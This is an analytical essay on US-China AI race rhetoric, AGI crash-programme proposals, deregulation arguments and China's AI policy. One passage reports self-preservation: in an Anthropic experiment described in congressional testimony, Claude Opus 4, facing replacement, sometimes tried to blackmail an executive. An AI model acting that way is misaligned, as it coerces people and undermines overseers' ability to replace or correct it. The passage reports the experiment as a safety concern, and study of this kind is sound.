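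The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* quotes the report's judgement that the US and China were "neck and neck" in their wider rivalry, with the leader varying by technology. This could justify spending more on research in general, but it is not evidence that China was trying to build AGI.

Lovely compared the claim to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. The warning helped John F. Kennedy win the presidency and justified a large military build-up. New intelligence then showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles and the Americans had dozens.

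He also found basic mistakes in the report, including repeated references to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed. They matter less than the missing evidence, because the commission could get product names wrong and still be right about China.

Helberg's main argument for the proposal was historical. He told Reuters that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. This supports the claim that AGI would be valuable, which few of the critics denied, but it doesn't show whether China was trying to get it first.

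Others replied to Lovely that official Chinese documents, some from 2017, are weak evidence of what the country's leaders privately want now. Lovely accepted this, but thought it telling that a commission whose job is to study China had found no better evidence. He was right to put the burden of proof on the commission. A secret Chinese programme might leave few public traces, but in that case the commission should have described it as a possibility. The public evidence of what China was actually doing points mostly to spreading AI through industry.

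The original Manhattan Project is a closer parallel than the missile gap. The United States built the bomb largely because it feared that Germany would get one first. Germany had given up on building a bomb in time for the war, and by late 1944 an American intelligence mission had found that it was nowhere near having one. The Manhattan Project continued anyway, and the United States used its bombs against Japan.

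### How far AGI resembles the bomb

The Manhattan Project had a clear goal, whereas AGI has no agreed definition and no agreed test for whether it has been achieved. Physicists knew by 1939 that splitting uranium atoms released enormous energy, and they could estimate how much material a bomb would need. In July 1945, a test in the New Mexico desert showed that the design worked.

Not knowing how to build AGI is a smaller problem. Ball asked who would choose among the leading AI companies' technical approaches. The Manhattan Project faced a similar choice and funded several methods at once, including rival ways of enriching uranium and a separate plutonium bomb. A government could do the same with AI laboratories, though it would lose some of the benefit of pooling their chips and staff.

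An AGI project would be much harder to keep secret than the Manhattan Project was. Most of the Manhattan Project's workers did not know what they were making. The government also did not announce that it was racing Germany, whereas the commission proposed its race with China in a public report. AI companies sell their products around the world and employ many foreigners, and Ball asked whether a national project would let those foreigners take part. The Manhattan Project relied heavily on scientists from abroad, so excluding foreigners could hurt an AGI project. But one of those scientists, the German-born physicist Klaus Fuchs, passed bomb designs to the Soviet Union.

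*America's Superintelligence Project* examines this security problem. The 12-month study drew on interviews with more than 100 specialists, including intelligence professionals and special forces operators. It concludes that setting up and securing such a project "wouldn't be easy". Better protection is still the strongest practical reason for involving the state, because the United States would have little or no lead if its AGI were stolen.

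The government also controlled the materials for the bomb. It owned the plants that enriched uranium and made plutonium, and worked with Britain to buy as much of the world's uranium ore as it could. Today, private companies own most AI chips, and factories in Taiwan make the best ones. A DX rating would give the government's chip orders priority over other orders, but it would not give the government a monopoly.

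AI development also may not need the government's money. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or very roughly $35 billion at today's prices. Luong cites estimates that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google spent at least $350 billion on AI in 2025 alone, about ten times as much. A state project could still help by speeding up permits for power stations or by combining computing power that is now split among competing companies.

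Ball quotes the chip analyst Dylan Patel, who thought in 2024 that China could build a data centre using a gigawatt of power, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, in six months, and could put a million chips in one place if it chose to. The United States had no data centres of that size ready at the time. If Patel was right, an American crash programme might push China into a contest of state mobilisation in which China has advantages.

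Ball objected to the whole comparison because a bomb is a single weapon, while AGI might be more like electricity, as CNAS had said of AI in 2018. He also asked whether the military would release AGI to the public or keep it for the government and selected partners. Most accounts of how AGI would make a country rich assume that companies would use it widely. Wide use would make AGI harder to keep secret, so the government would have to give up some of the economic benefit to protect its military lead.

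In November 2024, Ball expected the next generation of large models to disappoint and questioned whether anyone would need data centres costing $100 billion. AI has since improved quickly and companies have kept building data centres, which weakens that part of his case. But there is still no official answer to his questions about who would run a national project, and whether the government would merge the leading laboratories while also bringing antitrust cases against some of their owners.

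### What the atomic monopoly achieved

If AGI did resemble the bomb, the best guide to what a country would gain by winning the race would be the four years when only the United States had nuclear weapons. That monopoly did not let the United States dominate the Soviet Union. In 1946 the Soviet Union refused an American offer to place atomic energy under international control, while working on a bomb of its own. It tightened its hold on Eastern Europe, backed a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and cut off the land routes to West Berlin that June. The United States supplied the city by air for almost a year and did not use its bombs to force the roads open.

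The United States probably benefited somewhat from its atomic monopoly. The monopoly let the country send most of its soldiers home while still reassuring Western Europe, and it may have made Stalin more cautious about open war. Historians disagree about how much it affected him, because nobody can observe what he would have done without it.

The American nuclear monopoly achieved so little partly because the arsenal was small. In mid-1947 the United States had about 13 bombs, none of them assembled. It would have needed many more, and aircraft that could deliver them, to be confident of defeating the Soviet Union. A state with the first AGI could similarly have too few data centres or factories to exploit it.

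The American monopoly also ended sooner than expected. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need 20 years to build a bomb. In August 1949, it tested a close copy of the American plutonium bomb, built with Fuchs's help. The leading AI companies are usually only months ahead of their closest rivals, and their software is easier to copy than a plutonium factory.

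Advocates of racing can reasonably reply to this history that AGI, unlike an atomic bomb, could help build better versions of itself, so its owner might use even a short monopoly to get further ahead. The lesson of 1945–1949 therefore applies best if AI progress stays gradual. But a rival that feared a runaway lead would have more reason to act before it was too late. *The problem with a Manhattan Project for AGI* (Nusca, 2025) reports that in March 2025 Eric Schmidt, Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued against a government-backed Manhattan Project for AGI, which they thought could provoke China into retaliation or sabotage.

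Wang opposed the proposal only two months after taking out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". Schmidt had also spent years warning about Chinese competition. People who wanted the United States to win could still think a crash programme was a poor way to do it. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman went further in *The Manhattan Trap*, arguing that the usual reasons for racing are reasons against it.

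### What Washington did instead

In November 2025 Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme that the order calls "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The comparison has some historical basis, since several of the department's national laboratories grew out of the bomb project. But the order does not mention AGI. It directs the department to combine its supercomputers and scientific data into a single platform where researchers can train AI models and use AI agents to test ideas and automate experiments. The work covers fields such as nuclear energy, biotechnology and new materials.

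The order also describes a race for "global technology dominance" in AI, using some of the same language as the commission. The Genesis Mission, however, aims to use AI for science, which would make sense even if nobody ever built AGI. Better scientific tools could help someone build AGI later, as faster computers could, but that does not make the mission an AGI programme. The order did not provide the large, guaranteed funding that the commission wanted.

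In its 2025 report, the commission turned to other priorities. Its first recommendation was a new federal body to bring together the government's tools of economic pressure, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*. The commission still wanted a large technology programme, this time mainly for quantum technology, and still argued that the first country to succeed would gain lasting power. Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) quotes the commission's claim that whoever leads in quantum technology and AI "will control the encryption of the digital economy".

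The AI chapter of USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) concerns China's attempt to control every layer of the technology, from silicon wafers to finished models. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) describes two similarly practical recommendations that do not depend on AGI. Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would need independent security reviews and time-limited approval for sensitive uses in the United States. Companies exporting advanced AI chips to China would have to prove that the sales did not use up manufacturing capacity that America needed.

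Luong's March 2026 paper for the commission is also hard to reconcile with the 2024 proposal. It describes China as pursuing AI leadership through "ubiquitous adoption and iteration" rather than a single breakthrough model. If that is right, a crash programme would have prepared the United States for a race that China was not running. Luong leaves open whether China prefers this strategy or adopted it because it lacks advanced chips.

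Congress did order the Pentagon to plan for AGI. A Senate bill of July 2025 (LegiPlex, *US Federal Senate Bill SB2604*, 2025) would have created an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" there. The annual defence act that became law in December 2025 instead created the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, with AGI still among its duties. The deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee.

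The act, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), requires the committee to write a policy for systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence" and to study which technologies might lead to them. The committee must also consider how people could override such systems and how to defend against an enemy's AGI. These duties involve planning for AGI in the ordinary sense of the term, but the section does not create a programme to build it. The section also does not define AGI, and DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) borrowed a definition from IBM when covering the bill.

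Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, note that Congress gave the committee no staff or budget of its own and required it to meet only once every three months. The Pentagon had until 1 April 2026 to set it up. By the end of June, Basumallik et al. could find no public sign that it had done so, though they caution that the law does not require an announcement. Senator Jim Banks had asked the Pentagon in March for a briefing on its plans.

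The Pentagon has shown more urgency about using AI that companies have already built, and orders issued in 2026 treat adopting it as a race. In January Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department that "speed wins" and that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not reliably do what people intend. In June Trump ordered defence and intelligence agencies to review their purchasing rules within 120 days so they could adopt the most advanced models quickly.

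The new name of the Pentagon's main AI office overstates the Pentagon's interest in AGI. The Pentagon renamed it the "Super Intelligence Office" in November 2026, but *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (Military AI, 2026) reports that the office's mission and existing programmes stayed the same.

The steering committee's findings are due by 31 January 2027, and the Pentagon must publish the unclassified part. Congress has asked the committee to assess "any pursuit or development" of AGI by America's adversaries, wording that does not assume they are pursuing it. The report could supply the evidence about China that the commission left out in 2024, unless the Pentagon puts that evidence in a classified annex.

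## The race with China as a reason not to regulate

The race with China is used to argue against regulation as well as for export controls and a crash programme. The reasoning is that safety rules slow American developers and so help their Chinese rivals. Since 2024, opponents of regulation have used this argument against a safety bill in California, state AI laws in general, and a federal order that would only have set up voluntary reviews.

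### What the AI Action Plan derives from the race

The fullest official version of the argument is the White House's *America’s AI Action Plan* (2025), which the Trump administration released that July under the title "Winning the Race". Its opening claim is that the United States is racing for "global dominance" in AI, and that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set the world's standards. From this the White House concludes that private companies must be "unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape", and it recommends several steps:

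- The White House science office should ask businesses and the public which federal regulations hinder AI, and the budget office should work with every agency to revise or repeal them.
- Agencies that hand out AI-related money should consider each state's AI laws, and give less where those laws might make the money less effective.
- The Federal Communications Commission should examine whether state AI laws interfere with its own powers.
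- The government should review the Federal Trade Commission's investigations and settlements from the Biden years, and try to change or drop any that "unduly burden AI innovation".

Another chapter recommends faster permits for data centres and their power supply, partly through new exemptions from detailed environmental review.

The words "AGI" and "superintelligence" never appear in the plan. Its examples of AI's benefits are new medicines, new materials and the reading of ancient scrolls. Without the prospect of AGI, the case for cutting rules is much weaker, because a government that does not fear losing the race permanently can weigh the delay a rule causes against the harm it prevents, as governments do with medicines and aircraft.

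The plan does support some rules. It would require every institution with federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers, and would enforce this "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". It would also bar the government from buying language models that officials consider ideologically biased. But it recommends testing the most advanced models for dangers, including help with biological weapons, "in partnership with" the developers, who would not be obliged to take part. The plan also acknowledges that experts often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. CERRE (2026), a European think tank, concludes that the US government now uses the race to justify asserting influence over the whole AI industry, which brings its policy closer to China's.

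The White House's own account of what holds AI back implies that some rules would help the United States win the race. It says that slow adoption by large organisations is now a bigger obstacle than any shortage of models. It blames the slow adoption partly on complex regulation, but also on distrust of the technology and a lack of clear standards for governance and risk.

The White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump’s Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025) collects praise for the plan from the chip designer Arm, which expected data-centre building to speed up, and from the Business Roundtable, a lobby of chief executives. Two of the plan's three signatories came from the technology industry, David Sacks as an investor and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, as a former managing director at Scale AI.

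The plan built on Trump's decision, on his first day in office, to revoke Biden's 2023 order on AI. That order had required developers of the largest models to tell the government about their safety tests. According to Transformer, Sacks said that DeepSeek's R1 model proved Trump right to revoke it, because the order "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". DeepSeek released R1 on the same day Trump revoked the order, so it could only be a justification after the fact.

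### California's bill and the fight over state laws

The argument had its first big test in 2024 over SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of the most expensive models test them for severe dangers before release. It was the first proposal of its kind in the United States. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website, stopsb1047.com, with a call for Californians to contact their representatives and a warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The firm's co-founder Marc Andreessen had already written, in an essay against AI safety regulation, that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance".

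The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. His veto message did not mention China. He objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings. The China argument may still have helped defeat the bill by making it look extreme, but the public record doesn't show that it decided the outcome. A year later Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents.

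Opponents of state laws then turned to Washington. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI in a large budget bill. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that supporters warned the United States would lose the AI arms race to China without the ban. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1, so the warning failed to persuade even the president's own party. Three weeks later the Action Plan proposed using federal money to discourage state regulation, though it also said that Washington should not stop states from passing "prudent laws".

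Trump went further in December 2025 with an executive order, on the grounds that American companies had to be free of cumbersome regulation to beat the country's adversaries in the AI race. A president cannot cancel a state law, so the order relied on pressure. It told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. It also told the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered onerous, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with laws on that list. Finally, it asked officials to draft a bill for Congress that would override state AI laws, with exceptions for child safety and a few other subjects.

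Even after the order, CERRE described an "unresolved state-federal tension" in May 2026, with California and New York keeping laws close to the Biden approach. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) wrote in June that the federal government had resisted the states' initiatives and left the problem to Congress.

### The order Trump called off

By the spring of 2026, some of the pressure for rules came from business. Fortune (2026) reported growing concern in the banking industry and elsewhere about the most powerful new models. The White House drafted an order on AI and cybersecurity. The order would have set up a voluntary framework for the government to see models before their release, according to Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026).

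Trump was due to sign an AI security order on 21 May. The White House had invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft, and some executives were already on their way when it called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, Lawfare reports. Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and everybody else, and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead". He later said the order "could have been a blocker", according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Postpones Signing AI Security Order Over Parts He Disliked* (2026).

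Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Sacks had all spoken with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Zuckerberg and Musk run companies whose models the government would have reviewed. The timing suggests the calls mattered, but nobody has published what the three men said, so it is unclear whether they raised China or Trump came up with that reason himself. Much of Trump's political movement favours regulating AI, according to a second article in Fortune (2026).

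The reason he gave is hard to reconcile with the order, because a company that expected a review to slow it down could have declined to take part. The best reply is that voluntary schemes tend to become obligatory, since a company that refuses may lose government contracts, and a later president could make the reviews compulsory. That argument concerns future rules, much like the White House's complaint that Biden's order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime".

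On 2 June, 12 days after the cancelled ceremony, the White House released a version of the order, but Trump kept using the China argument. Asked in September whether the industry should slow down or face tighter rules, he said the United States was "leading China in AI" and that he wanted to keep it that way, according to a Reuters report quoted in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Later that month he signed an accord with leading companies, again consisting of voluntary commitments.

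### Who has used the argument, and for what

*When the Chips are Down* (2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lu, Snell and Hashim, gives the most detailed account of where this reasoning came from. It traces the claim about China through testimony, advertisements, industry papers and official reports since 2017, and compares what each speaker wanted with what they stood to gain. One of the four also wrote Transformer's history of the race narrative, much of which is based on this paper.

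The claim's purpose has changed over time. Technology companies first used it to fend off regulation, as Zuckerberg did before the Senate in 2018. Defence suppliers used it to sell to the Pentagon, whose annual AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Palantir's chief executive said the choice was between America owning AI and its adversaries owning it. His company won contracts worth up to $10 billion in this period, and Scale AI won one worth $249 million. Under Biden, the claim supported chip controls, and its main proponents included Eric Schmidt, RAND, the Georgetown think tank CSET and Anthropic. Under Trump, it supports looser regulation and wider exports, and its main proponents are Sacks, Andreessen Horowitz, Meta and OpenAI.

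Opponents of regulation have also invoked China in debates outside AI. In September 2021 a leading technology lobby group published a paper attacking antitrust bills as a threat to the "innovation race" with China, according to a timeline by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. Two months earlier Biden had drawn the opposite conclusion from the rivalry with China in his order on competition, which stated that the answer to foreign monopolies was more competition at home, not tolerance of domestic monopolies.

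Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes, in a passage quoted by Rendall and colleagues, that the story of a US–China race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". The history supports a narrower claim, that many of the people who told the story profited from it. It cannot show how often the story changed a decision, because that would require a comparison with similar decisions in which nobody mentioned China. The Senate's 99–1 vote and Newsom's veto message are two cases where the argument was prominent but seems to have had little effect. The people who made the argument also wanted incompatible things, as the dispute between Anthropic and Nvidia over chip sales shows, so they cannot all belong to a single industry campaign.

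### OpenAI's requests and its China arguments

In March 2025, OpenAI sent the White House its proposals for the upcoming AI Action Plan. The publication Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in the document, with China appearing in every policy proposal. OpenAI also warned that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". It used the race with China to justify a wide range of requests.

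| What OpenAI asked for | How China came into it | What OpenAI would gain |
|---|---|---|
| Relief from state AI laws, in exchange for voluntary cooperation with the federal government | China benefits if American companies have to comply with burdensome state laws | Lower legal costs and no compulsory tests |
| Freedom to train models on copyrighted works | Chinese developers will use such works anyway, and America would forfeit its lead | No licence fees, and a stronger position in lawsuits |
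| Faster building of data centres and power supply | America needs them to compete with China | More computing power, sooner |
| Wider use of AI in government | Democratic governments should set an example while China spreads authoritarian AI | A very large customer |
| Export rules that help American AI spread abroad | Other countries might otherwise adopt Chinese systems | More foreign customers |

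The argument for data centres is sound, within limits, because the United States leads in computing power but is weak in electricity supply. The copyright argument is weaker. Paying authors would cost American companies money, but they have far more of it than their Chinese rivals, though having to negotiate with millions of rights holders could be a real obstacle. The argument about state laws depends on how much those laws slow anyone down.

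All five requests would have served OpenAI even if China had no AI industry. An official therefore cannot use the China argument to identify the important ones, though this doesn't make any of them wrong. Four of the five appear in some form in the Action Plan, which does not mention copyright, the subject of the fifth. OpenAI was one of more than 10,000 respondents, many of whom wanted similar things, so the overlap is poor evidence of its influence.

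The companies have also put money into elections. In August 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a fund that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates). By the spring of 2026 it had raised over $100 million to support "pro-AI" candidates and oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta has started two super PACs, one for AI policy in California and one for state candidates elsewhere. It also funds the American Edge Project, which ran television and Facebook advertisements about the race. The project's head argued that uncoordinated state laws would let China "surge ahead". On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards.

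### The Regulation Sacrifice

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that every month of extra speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk that oversight could achieve. Each government then thinks that restraining itself would help the other. If both act on that belief, both drop their safeguards and neither gains on its rival, an outcome Abiri calls "mutually assured deregulation".

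Abiri sets aside whether the race is real and asks whether deregulation would deliver the security it promises. A government gains from dropping a safety rule only if

s × V > R,

where s is the number of months the rule costs its developers, V is what a month of extra lead is worth, and R is the added danger of doing without the rule. The formula is a simplification, but each of the three assumptions Abiri attacks corresponds to one of its terms.

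He thinks V is small because leads do not last. The measured performance gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from nine to two per cent in 13 months. He thinks s is small, and sometimes negative, because clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment. He thinks R is large because he expects more cyberattacks and AI-generated disinformation in the near term, then easier access to biological weapons, and eventually AGI that its developers cannot control. A rival's safeguards would not protect a country from its own companies' mistakes.

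If he is right about all three, the situation is less tragic than the title of his paper implies. A government would do better to keep its safety rules whatever its rival did, so it would not need a treaty first. The trap exists only if the rules slow a country down a lot and speed is worth having, because then each side gains by deregulating alone, but both end up worse off if they both do it.

The estimate of V is the most open to challenge. The two per cent gap on general tests dates from early 2025, and the gap could be larger in the skills that matter most. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion would also object that past leads are a poor guide to a lead at the moment when AI starts to improve itself. But they also have reason to think R is very high at that moment, because loss of control would then be hardest to reverse. The prospect of AGI therefore raises the stakes on both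 sides of the inequality and cannot by itself justify dropping the rules.

There is some sign that restraint in one country affects the other. Samm Sacks, of New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant told the meeting that the plan's first line, about global dominance, made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. This is a single remark, but it describes the same mechanism as Abiri does, from the Chinese side.

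### The case for fewer rules

Defenders of deregulation have better arguments than the slogan about beating China, and the most practical one concerns the number of state laws. State legislators introduced hundreds of AI bills in 2025, and a developer offers much the same model in all 50 states. If states define "high risk" or "developer" differently, the developer has to satisfy each definition or follow the strictest everywhere. One large state could then set policy for the whole country, even though people in other states had no vote on it. Legal advice costs roughly the same for a company of 20 people as for one of 20,000, so the burden falls hardest on start-ups.

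This is a good argument for a single federal law, but not for the ten-year ban on state rules, which would have left no law in place because Congress had nothing to replace them with. The argument also does not depend on competition with China.

Another argument is that regulation could stop American technology from becoming the world's standard. If hospitals and governments around the world build on American models, they will adopt American technical formats and habits, and switching later will be expensive. On this view, a rule that delays American products by a year could lose markets for decades. R Street Institute's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China* defends the plan along these lines and calls the Biden approach "fear-based". The advantage of being first is uncertain, though. The economist Jason Furman thinks it will probably matter only in some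 areas, according to Sweet (2026), in *Who’ll win AI race?*. Governments can also set standards by regulating. The European Union shaped privacy practice worldwide with a 2018 law, although it had few leading internet companies.

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, argues that rules bind the United States and China unequally. American companies will more or less obey any regulation because courts enforce it, while the Communist Party can make sure Chinese companies do not. The institute compares this to German evasion of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet conduct under Cold War arms control. It adds that because China is behind in models and hardware, it gains whenever everyone else slows down.

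The warning is serious for treaties, which achieve little if one side cheats. It applies less to domestic law, because an American rule about testing American models protects Americans whether or not China has an equivalent. Since August 2023, China has in fact required companies to pass a security assessment and register with its internet regulator before offering a chatbot to the public. The assessment mostly concerns political content, but American federal law has never required any check before release.

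### Winning as necessary but not sufficient

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, took a position between the two camps before a House committee on China in June 2025, while the Senate was still considering the ban on state laws. In *Testimony of Jack Clark* (2025), he accepted most of the race argument. He repeated his company's prediction that powerful AI would arrive soon and said that AI built under authoritarian rule would carry authoritarianism with it. But he called winning "a necessary but not sufficient achievement", because the country also had to get safety right.

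Clark gave an example from his own company, Anthropic, which had put its model Claude Opus 4 in charge of email at a fictional firm. The emails showed that an executive who planned to replace the model was having an affair, and in some runs the model tried to blackmail him. Clark stressed that this was an extreme experiment and that models from other leading laboratories behaved similarly. A country would gain little from being first to build a system that behaved this way.

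His other evidence concerned misuse. Anthropic put 24 worrying questions about biological weapons to DeepSeek's updated R1, which refused 4, while two Claude models refused 12 and 13. Clark concluded that America could manage such risks at home but not in China. But the Claude models did not refuse about half of the questions, which suggests that American developers had not fully managed these risks either.

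"Necessary but not sufficient" leaves open what to do when speed and safety conflict, and Clark avoids that choice in his recommendations. He asked for stronger export controls, more money for the government to test models, and faster adoption of AI by federal agencies, including through shorter purchasing procedures. None of these would force an American developer to wait, and Anthropic would gain from faster adoption because it sells models to intelligence agencies. That month Amodei had publicly opposed the ban on state laws and called for a federal rule on transparency, so the company did favour some binding obligations, though it already largely met them.

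### Whether safety rules can change a national lead

There is little direct evidence on how much safety rules slow AI developers. Rules that delay a model's release are different from rules that delay work on its successor. Suppose an American laboratory builds a new model every six months, is six months ahead of a Chinese rival that works at the same pace, and must now give outsiders a month to test each model.

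- If it can work on the next model during the test, each release comes a month late. Its lead in released models falls once, from six months to five, and stays there. Its lead in research does not change.
- If it must stop work until the test ends, each cycle takes seven months instead of six. It loses another month every time, and the rival draws level after six cycles, or three and a half years.

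The main demands in the American disputes were that laboratories publish their safety practices, report incidents and test models before release, all of which fall under the first case. These requirements would affect the race even less if AGI is the prize, because in forecasts of an intelligence explosion, laboratories pull ahead by using their newest models internally for research, which a rule about public release does not restrict. A rule that restricted internal use, however, could mean losing a real lead.

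The available comparisons suggest that regulation need not slow AI development much, though none is conclusive. Anthropic began voluntary testing with the government in August 2024, and Clark told Congress that it had since released some of the world's most capable models. This shows that testing can be quick when a company is free to ignore the result. Privacy law delayed the European launch of Google's chatbot Bard by about two months in 2023 but did not slow Google's work on the model. Abiri cites a review of research on environmental rules, which found generally small effects on competitiveness and some gains in cleaner technology. The comparison with AI is limited, because car makers had decades to adapt to such rules, while an AI model may be out of date within a year.

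If Biden's order had been holding back American companies, their lead over China should have grown after it ended. Later estimates of that lead, including Clark's, which put DeepSeek about six months behind, don't show that it did. But the estimates are too rough to rule out a small effect, and the order had required little of the companies.

Money and chips appear to affect the race far more than regulation does. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese laboratories lack computing power because of export controls and limited capital. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. If each of those four hired 1,000 people to handle safety rules, at $500,000 each, it would cost $2 billion in total, about 0.3 per cent of their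 planned 2026 spending. Ferguson likewise sees no meaningful regulation of the race in either country and thinks its only constraints are financial and physical.

Permits are the exception, because a company whose data centre waits two years for a grid connection has less computing power in the meantime, and China builds power stations much faster. The Action Plan's chapter on infrastructure is therefore more likely to affect the race than its chapter on red tape. The companies have the best evidence on whether safety rules slow them down. They could publish how many days each model waited for a required test or report, and whether work on the next model stopped during the wait.

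## Whether China is racing to AGI

The American arguments for chip controls, a crash programme and lighter regulation all assume that China is trying to build AGI first. Several Chinese companies say they want to build it, but the government's aims are less clear. It wants China to lead the world in AI and it supports some research on AGI, but its detailed targets mostly concern the use of AI in factories, public services and daily life. It has announced no national project to reach AGI before the United States.

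Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define racing to AGI as making it the main purpose of a country's AI policy to get there first. By that definition, China could want AGI and fund research on it for decades without racing.

### The Chinese term for AGI

The usual Chinese term for AGI is *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能). *Rengong zhineng* means AI, and *tongyong* means general in the sense of widely usable. Economists also use *tongyong* for general-purpose technologies such as electricity. The phrase can therefore mean a machine that matches people at nearly everything, or a model that handles many tasks, as any chatbot does.

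*Tongyong* AI can mean either "general-purpose AI" or "artificial general intelligence", and English translations usually choose the second. In May 2023, Beijing's city government published measures to promote *tongyong* AI. They covered computing power, training data, research on large models, practical uses and regulation, all of which would help a company that only wanted to sell a better chatbot. So the phrase alone is weak evidence that an official expects or wants human-level AI.

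Chinese has a separate term for superintelligence, and attitudes toward it differ from attitudes toward AGI. In January 2026 the People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper, interviewed Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The interviewer, a commentator for the paper, contrasted people's enthusiasm for AGI with how they talk about superintelligence. An English version, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), presents Zeng's case for making safety the top priority.

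### From the 2017 plan to the Shanghai speech

The State Council's 2017 plan called for China to keep pace with the leading countries in AI by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. By then the core AI industry was to be worth more than 1 trillion yuan, about $140 billion at recent exchange rates.

General AI appeared in the plan as one topic in a long list of basic research. CSET's *China's Advanced AI Research* gives it more weight. It examines three fields named in the plan (conventional AI research, brain-inspired AI and brain-computer interfaces), describes work at about 30 Chinese organisations, and concludes that China sees this research as leading towards general AI. This is good evidence that China was interested in AGI early on, but it doesn't show that the state expected to get there soon or thought that being first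 would be decisive.

Sui Jigang (2026), a policy researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, writes in the state newspaper *Guangming Daily* that China's core AI industry was worth over 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025. If he counts the same businesses as the plan did, China reached the plan's 2030 target for the size of the industry five years early and without AGI.

The Politburo, the Party's top leadership, mentioned AGI in April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT. It said China should attach importance to developing *tongyong* AI, build a good environment for innovation and guard against the risks. This was one sentence in a statement mainly about the economy.

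The State Council launched the "AI+" initiative in August 2025 to spread AI through science, industry, consumer products, public services, government and international cooperation. The initiative does not mention AGI. Its targets are for new smart devices and AI agents to reach 70 per cent penetration by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. A government that expected AGI to upend the economy before 2030 might still want to spread AI this widely, but it would have little reason to make that its main programme.

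The 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, mentions general AI again, but commits the state only to exploring paths to it. The plan gives far more attention to applications. Yang Jianlei (2026), a computer scientist at Beihang University writing in the Party journal *Hongqi Wengao*, quotes the plan's instruction to make full use of China's data, complete range of industries and many settings for trying out AI. Sui likewise describes the plan as moving AI beyond research problems and into industry, welfare and the running of society.

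Xi Jinping gave his fullest recent account of AI policy in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, at the opening of the World AI Conference. According to a commentary by the state news agency Xinhua (2026), he proposed developing AI openly, keeping it safe and controllable, respecting different civilisations and improving global governance. Xinhua's account does not mention AGI, but Xi did ask how people should get along with machines once machines begin to think. He also called for AI to remain "under human control", as translated in *China's Mythos Moment*, published by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. The newsletter describes the speech as moving technical AI safety to the top of the policy agenda.

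China's leaders still care about technological competition. The website of the state broadcaster CCTV (2026) quotes Xi describing AI as a strategic lever for winning the initiative in global technology competition. *Shooting the Suns* (Bequelin 2026) traces such language to a much older habit of treating science as a means of development and state-building. On that view, AI is the latest of many technologies in which China wants to catch up, an aim that makes sense even without AGI.

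### Where the money and computing power go

China's known spending does not suggest that the state is quietly putting its best resources into AGI while its official plans describe smart factories. The third round of the national chip fund, set up in 2024, has 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), nearly six times the 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion) in the national AI industry fund set up the following January. Chips are useful for AGI, but also for cars, phones and missiles. Four American companies plan to spend roughly 80 times the AI fund's total in 2026 alone.

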